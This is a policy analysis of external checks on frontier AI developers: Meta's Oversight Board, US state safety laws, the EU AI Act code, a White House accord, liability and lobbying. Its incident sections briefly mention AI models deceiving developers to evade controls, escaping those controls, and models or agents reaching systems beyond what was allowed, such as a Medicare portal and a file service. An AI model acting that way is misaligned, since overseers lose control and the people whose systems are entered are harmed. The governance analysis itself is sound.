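3. A panel of five, including someone from the region concerned, compares Meta's decision with the company's own rules and with international human rights law. A majority of the full Board can send the panel's draft to a new panel.
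4. The Board publishes its reasons, normally within 90 days.
5. Meta must restore or remove the post within seven days, unless that would break the law.
6. The Board may also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta has to reply publicly within 60 days, but it can refuse.

The Board therefore has effective power over individual posts, but it can only advise on the rules. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful conduct, and the Board had no vote on either change. Three months later the Board criticised Meta for announcing them hastily.

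*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two Board members, reports more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, but the Board has an interest in looking effective. The figure doesn't separate full from partial adoption. It also gives every recommendation the same weight, so Meta could reach 75% by accepting the ones that were easy to carry out. Translating Facebook's rules into Punjabi counts for as much as changing how the company treats celebrities' posts.

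Wong and Floridi (2022) gave a more mixed assessment in *Meta's Oversight Board*, a review of academic work, press coverage and documents from Meta and the Board. They credited the Board with making moderation more transparent, firmly overruling Meta and prompting reforms through its recommendations. They saw its main weaknesses as its narrow jurisdiction, its limited impact and Meta's power to decide whether a ruling on one post also applied to similar ones.

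The Board also depends on Meta for facts because its members cannot go into the company and check for themselves. When the Board reviewed Donald Trump's suspension in 2021, Facebook refused to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions. The Board later complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal.

### Would an oversight board work for AI safety?

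Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to create bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. Members should come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause, and the company should not be able to withdraw funding. The company should obey binding decisions and respond publicly to advice. They contrast this with Anthropic's trust, whose governing agreement is not public. Both authors belong to the institution they recommend, which they admit is far from perfect.

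Their conditions on tenure and money would suit an AI developer as well as a social network. An Anthropic trustee, who needs reappointment every year, has more to lose from a disagreement than a member with a longer fixed term. But the cases would be very different. Users have already seen most posts that reach Meta's Board, and a lawyer can compare them with a written rule. A dispute about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon depends on test results that few people can interpret and nobody should publish in full.

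Assessors could give an oversight board information it lacks by reporting confidentially on what the tests showed and how far to trust them. The board would then decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The public would read a version of the report without the dangerous details, together with the assessors' statement on whether the omissions changed the conclusion.

Some tests could also protect both sides' secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes "double-blind" evaluations, which run in a protected area of a computer. The developer and the assessor agree beforehand on the exact code that will run there, so the developer never sees the questions and the assessor never sees the model's weights. This works for testing a model, but not for finding out whether staff ignored an alert.

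The Board's procedure would need larger changes because its cases start with a complaint, and nobody outside a developer can complain about a model that is still in training. An AI board would need automatic triggers, such as a model crossing a named threshold, a severe incident, or a proposal to weaken the safety policy. Without the last trigger, the company could respond to an unwelcome ruling by rewriting the rule, as Meta remained free to do. Employees and assessors should also be able to refer cases.

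Timing also matters more for an AI developer's board than for Meta's. If Meta's Board takes 90 days to restore a post, the author loses three months of readers. A developer can switch off a model it hosts, but it cannot undo an attack the model has already helped with, and it cannot recall weights it has published. The board would therefore have to rule before release, and 90 days is more than twice as long as the six-week delay that Anthropic imposed on its own training in 2026.

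A shorter deadline raises the problem of what happens if the board misses it. If silence counts as approval, a developer gains by handing over its evidence late, but if it counts as refusal, a slow board could hold back a useful model indefinitely without giving a reason. One solution is to start a 30-day review period only when the assessors confirm the evidence is complete, and to allow a single extension with published reasons.

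Meta's record is also weak evidence of how a company would behave when obeying a ruling is expensive. Restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas the delay in the earlier worked example would cost the developer $200 million. Meta obeys the Board because it promised to in the charter, and no law requires it to keep the Board going. An AI developer that wanted its promise to hold even when a ruling was costly would have to put it in a contract that someone else could enforce.

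## Laws, regulators and courts

A developer can stop obeying an oversight board it created, but a statute binds it without its consent. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety policies they publish. But the American laws let each developer decide how strict its policy is and when to change it. European regulators have more power to intervene, mostly once a model is on the market.

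### Three American laws with one pattern

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

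The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a safety policy for catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the dangers of models the company uses only internally.

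According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the law only requires developers to disclose whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. It doesn't set standards for doing so, so a company could set a very high threshold for catastrophic risk and still comply. However, a company that breaks a promise it has published can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

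That combination gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend vague promises. A statement that a developer "may utilize" monitoring, as xAI's policy put it, is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to monitor every internal test. But publishing policies encourages precision, because customers and journalists can compare a vague policy with a rival's precise one.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. It has the same size thresholds and requires developers to address the same ten subjects, but they must describe them "in detail". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's Department of Financial Services gets broad authority to write further rules, which California's Office of Emergency Services lacks. New York could therefore make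 its requirements stricter without a new statute.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. Like a licence, it is required in advance, but the department cannot refuse a company because its safeguards are poor. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

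Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). The law uses the same definitions and adds a compulsory annual audit. It takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

### The European Union's act and code

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These companies must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

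A code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign its *Safety and Security Chapter* commit to creating, implementing and updating a safety framework, and to notifying the European Commission's AI Office of it. The code has stricter content requirements than the American laws. Signatories must always consider four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They cannot drop manipulation from their assessments under the code, as OpenAI did with persuasion in its Preparedness Framework in 2025.

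Signatories must also decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and they may proceed only if they conclude that they are. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the Commission's supervision.

Signing the code is optional. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the American signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can withdraw its signature at any time but would still have to show by other means that it complied with the act.

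The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's powers. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $40 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for a single violation.

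| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | 10²⁵ operations (presumption) | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| In force | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Requires a safety policy | Yes, for signatories | Yes | Yes | Yes |
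| Prescribes content | Named risks and a process | Subjects only | Subjects only, in detail | Subjects only |
| Publication of changes | To the AI Office; public summary where needed | Within 30 days, with reasons | Within 30 days, with reasons | Within 30 days, with reasons |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
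| Outside checks | Outside model tests, with exceptions | None required | None required | Annual audit |
| Power to halt a model | Yes, for models on the market | No | No, apart from the filing duty | No, apart from the filing duty |

### Audits, compulsory and voluntary

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's framework, reporting and disclosure duties. Those duties include following its own policy, so the auditor checks that too. None of the four studies that OpenAI agreed to in November 2026 examines this.

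The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general's access to the report is also subject to redactions.

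The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The law forbids payments that depend on the audit's result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The law does not specify whether other business between them counts as such an interest. This would matter for a firm like Accenture, which has other business with Anthropic.

An auditor in Illinois checks whether a developer complies with rules the developer wrote, and can only recommend improvements to that compliance. The auditor would report a developer that broke a promise to run its monitors, but a developer whose policy didn't promise monitoring could pass the audit without doing any.

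California chose a voluntary system in SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The law requires a state agency to set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations" by January 2028. Developers do not have to hire one to operate in the state, according to the chaptered text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported.

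SB 813 could still influence developers through the courts. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A developer might therefore pay for an audit to help its defence, and a victim's lawyer might ask a developer without one why it had not been audited. But if the standards are lax, a company could gain a legal advantage from a weak audit.

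### When a developer weakens a published safeguard

Suppose a large developer promises in its policy that an automated filter will check every answer about dangerous pathogens. Business customers complain that the filter blocks legitimate research. On 1 March 2027, the developer amends its policy to exempt them from the filter.

In California, the developer can make the change without permission or advance notice. If the change is a "material modification", the developer must publish the new policy and a justification on its website within 30 days, by 31 March, but does not have to send the policy to any state office. The law does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025). Removing the filter for a whole class of customers surely qualifies, but the developer is the first to decide whether a change counts, and a narrower exemption might be open to argument.

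The exemption could therefore operate for a month before the public learned of it. The ban on misleading statements might shorten that period, because a developer that still advertised the old promise after abandoning it could be making a false statement about its compliance. It would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

California's attorney general could sue if the company published late, misled the public or exempted customers before it amended the policy. An exemption on 15 February would break the old policy for two weeks, until the amendment on 1 March allowed it. The act does not explain how to count violations. The maximum penalty would be $1 million if a court treated the two weeks without the filter as one violation, or $500 million if it counted each of 500 exempted customers separately.

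In the EU, a developer that has signed the code must give the AI Office the unredacted policy within five business days of confirming the amendment, which means by Monday, 8 March. A changelog must explain how and why the policy changed. The developer would probably also have to revise its Model Report, because the report relied on the filter to justify releasing the model. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the AI Office must receive the original report before the model goes on the market.

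The public would learn less than the AI Office, because information that companies send to the office falls under the act's confidentiality rules, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signatories must publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A European official might know about the exemption on 8 March, while European users first read about it three weeks later on the Californian web page.

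Of these authorities, only the Commission has a specific power over the change itself. It could ask the developer to restore the filter or add another safeguard, and could restrict or withdraw the model if it found a serious risk. It would first have to gather evidence and hear the company, so the exemption would probably stay in effect in the meantime. California's attorney general would have to find a different law to stop the exemption. He does, however, get 21 days' notice of certain structural changes at OpenAI under his agreement with its foundation.

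The Commission's position would be weaker if the developer had instead removed a safeguard from an internal test, because the EU act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. SB 53 explicitly covers internal use but lets the developer decide how to manage it.

### Incidents that governments learn about late

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. In New York and Illinois the limit is 72 hours. In all three states, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

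The definition is narrow. The three states count thefts of model weights and losses of control only if they cause death or injury, and other harm only if it results from a catastrophic risk. They also count a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach physically hurt nobody and did no known damage close to $1 billion, so whether it qualified would depend on how a court read the deception clause. The European code has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day limit.

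The Australian government depended on OpenAI to notice and disclose the company's access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the access late and could act only afterwards, when it held an inquiry. Australian taxpayers paid for the investigation, although their government had no part in setting the rules under which OpenAI ran its models.

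SB 53 would not have solved this problem. It requires developers to report to California, but not to warn a foreign government or the organisation whose systems a model has entered. Data breach laws may require such a warning, but this usually depends on what information was exposed. A duty to tell the victim within 72 hours of a reasonable suspicion would be more useful to someone in Australia's position than an annual report to the Californian legislature.

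The states exempt developers' incident reports from public records laws. The public will mostly get annual reports of anonymised totals, which California officials will start publishing in January 2027. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed report could help an attacker, but a hospital cannot use anonymised totals to decide whether to stop using a particular model.

### The White House accord

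On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, and said he would name someone to oversee it. But without a statute, an overseer cannot fine a company or order it to keep a safeguard. Users and victims cannot sue over a breach either. If a company falsely told customers that it complied, regulators might be able to act under consumer law, but only over the false claim.

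Voluntary agreements can still affect companies' conduct, and the commitments could become a model for legislation. For now, a company can reinterpret or abandon them with no penalty beyond bad publicity and the president's disapproval.

### Federal pre-emption

The American constitution lets Congress override state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. Trump wants this to happen to state AI laws. In a December 2025 executive order, he directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with what the order calls a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The order's two main instruments are Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to states' broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. In a later policy framework, Trump also asked Congress to pre-empt state rules on AI development.

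An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law. A court would have to find that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, or Congress would have to pass a new statute overriding it. States have continued to legislate. New York completed its act in March 2026, Illinois passed one in July and California added SB 813 in September. When he signed the Illinois act, Governor Pritzker said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling.

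Under a single national law, developers would not have to satisfy several regulators, and Texans would have the same protection as Californians without relying on a legislature they cannot elect. The effect on outsiders would depend on what replaced the state laws. If Congress replaced them with only a duty to publish a general policy, the public would lose the 30-day rule on changes, the penalties for broken promises and the Illinois audit.

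The state laws make some provision for federal rules to replace them. California and New York can accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as their own. Illinois also requires the federal rules to include an equivalent audit. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. A military contract could therefore displace part of a state's safety rules, even though the people those rules protect are not party to it.

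California and Illinois both bar local governments from regulating how frontier AI developers manage catastrophic risk. California's ban covers local rules adopted since the start of 2025, so San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, cannot set its own rules on this.

### Making developers pay

Liability is a legal duty to compensate people for harm. It can make a strict safety policy cheaper for the developer than a lax one, although it gives outsiders no vote on the policy.

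A victim who sues for negligence usually has to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused her loss. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. If B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss, a company is negligent when it omits a precaution for which

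B < P × L.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring a test costs $1 million and prevents a 2% chance of a break-in that would cost other firms $100 million. The expected loss is 0.02 × $100 million = $2 million, which is more than the monitoring costs, so the developer should pay for it and would be negligent not to. If victims always sued and won, the developer would have a financial reason to install the monitors without anyone ordering it to.

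A developer has less financial reason to take precautions when victims often can't prove their case. If they could prove it only one time in four, the developer would expect to pay 0.25 × $2 million = $500,000, so it would save money by skipping the $1 million precaution. In principle, courts could correct this by awarding four times the loss when a victim wins, but they rarely know how many other victims failed.

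One advantage of liability over a detailed statute is that it can apply to dangers legislators did not foresee. A court can ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care when agents turned a file service into a message board, even if no legislature predicted that they would. Liability also lets the developer choose the cheapest way to prevent harm, but an outsider who disagrees with that choice has no say until somebody has suffered a loss.

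### Lawsuits followed by changes in internal rules

Developers sometimes change their rules after a lawsuit, but the lawsuit may not be the reason. Lawsuits over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in British Columbia, preceded a change in internal rules. The cases may have prompted the change by making the old rules look like a financial risk. But a mass shooting also brings press coverage, political pressure and distress among a company's staff, any of which could have led to the same change.

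Better evidence that a lawsuit caused a new rule would be a settlement or court order requiring the rule, or internal messages in which managers cite the lawsuit as their reason. Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee meets that standard because the company agreed to create it in a settlement with shareholders.

A lawsuit sometimes comes too late to have started a rule change. OpenAI was already rewriting its rules when a non-profit sued it in September 2026 over the Hugging Face breach, though the lawsuit may have influenced the details or speed of the work.

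California's suit against OpenAI seeks court-ordered changes as well as money. If the state wins those changes, a judge could enforce a safeguard that OpenAI would no longer be free to drop, which would give a state official and a court effective power over an internal rule. However, OpenAI could appeal, and a settlement might replace precise duties with looser ones. The residents on whose behalf the state sued would probably have no vote on a settlement's terms.

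Lawsuits can also inform the public without changing any rule, as Elon Musk's case did through testimony. The parties to a lawsuit can demand documents and question managers under oath, which a safety policy doesn't allow its readers to do.

### Proof, delay and very large harms

Victims of an AI system can find it hard to prove who caused their loss, because the developer holds the logs and an attacker may have used several companies' models as well as non-AI tools. Even Hugging Face did not initially know who had attacked it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible. That is fair as a rule of evidence, but it favours developers because they have the logs.

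Litigation is also slow compared with AI development. Anthropic put five new versions of its policy into effect in less than five months of 2026, so a case that takes three years may end with a ruling on a policy the developer replaced long ago. The ruling could still establish what reasonable care requires, which would influence later policies. But the victim may go bankrupt before compensation arrives.

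The largest harms would cost more than any company could pay. Compulsory insurance would help with losses somewhat larger than a company's assets, and an insurer could require safeguards before selling a policy. But no insurer could cover a catastrophe that also destroyed much of the economy the insurer had invested in.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way around this limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of an uninsurable disaster, so that the developer would pay for the larger risk while it still had money.

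An invented example illustrates both the idea and the difficulty. Suppose an unsafe practice carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million. It also carries a 1 in 100 chance of a $10 million accident. To make the developer face the whole expected loss through the smaller accidents, a court would have to add

$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion

to the damages for each one. That is 1,000 times the victim's loss. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so legislation would probably be necessary. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and an error by a factor of ten would turn $10 billion into $1 billion or $100 billion.

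Liability therefore works best for harms that are moderate, visible and traceable to one company. Rules that apply before a release suit the largest dangers better, but the American statutes contain few such rules beyond requiring developers to describe what they have chosen to do.

### Who can start each process

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. New York and Illinois also leave penalties to their attorneys general, and their laws create no private right of action. An injured person there cannot sue for a breach of the act itself but can still bring an ordinary claim for the injury.

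| Process | Who can start it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for breaking an American framework law | The state's attorney general | A fine |
| Penalty for a missing disclosure statement | The responsible department or agency in New York or Illinois | $1,000 a day |
| Action under the EU act | The European Commission | A fine, new safeguards, restriction or recall |
| Claim for compensation | A person or firm that suffered a loss | Money, and sometimes a court order |
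| Complaint about a breach of the White House accord | Anyone, informally | No legal consequence |

The EU's AI Act gives some outsiders formal ways to raise concerns about general-purpose AI models with the European Commission. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a systemic risk, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider. Anybody can complain to a national authority about a breach of the act, but only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and it decides in each case whether to act.

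Members of the public can report an incident in all three American states. Officials must review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public. A security researcher who discovers that a model has escaped its developer's controls could therefore submit good evidence and never receive an answer. Whistleblower clauses in the California and Illinois acts give employees more protection when they report a danger, but employees also depend on an official to act.

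Giving only a public official the right to enforce the law keeps competitors from using it to harass each other and thousands of people from suing over the same late report. But an official has a limited budget and many other duties, and California's attorney general serves a state whose budget depends on AI companies. Allowing victims to ask a judge to review a refusal to act would be a modest check on those pressures without letting everyone sue.

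### How developers shape the laws that bind them

The American bills lost several of their stricter provisions before they became law. New York's original bill would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). Of the American proposals discussed here, this ban came closest to a legal power to stop a release, but the final text omits it. The original maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one, but the legislature cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

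An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but the enacted law requires none. An earlier version of SB 813, another California bill, would have had a state commission publish minimum and advanced safety standards for AI auditors. Lawmakers replaced the commission with an existing agency that sets criteria for designating auditors.

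These changes suit developers, but that does not prove that lobbying caused each one. Governor Kathy Hochul said New York's bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That was a reasonable concern about a ban on "unreasonable" risk, because a developer could not easily have known in advance whether it was breaking the law. It explains the lower fines much less well, since a clear rule can carry a large penalty. Developers also do not always get their way. Illinois kept its audit duty, which was contentious among some industry groups, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*.

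Developers also influence the law through their existing practices. California's legislature observed that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and then made publication compulsory. Under the act, companies must explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". If the leading developers agree on weak practices, a company can follow them and still comply with the law.

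The EU invited much wider participation, and nearly 1,000 stakeholders contributed to its code, including academics, civil society groups and developers. But while the Commission will ask signatories to consent to any updated text, people the models might harm have no matching right. California's SB 813 directs the state agency to form working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. Consumer, labour and civil society organisations appear only in the bill's list of groups the agency may consult "as appropriate".

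Legislators need developers' knowledge because a rule written without it might require an impossible test or miss the most serious danger. But the same companies can supply the technical evidence, warn about the cost and propose their current practice as the standard. A legislature could reduce its dependence on them by funding its own experts. It could also publish the amendments each company requested, so that voters at least know whose proposal removed a ban or an audit.
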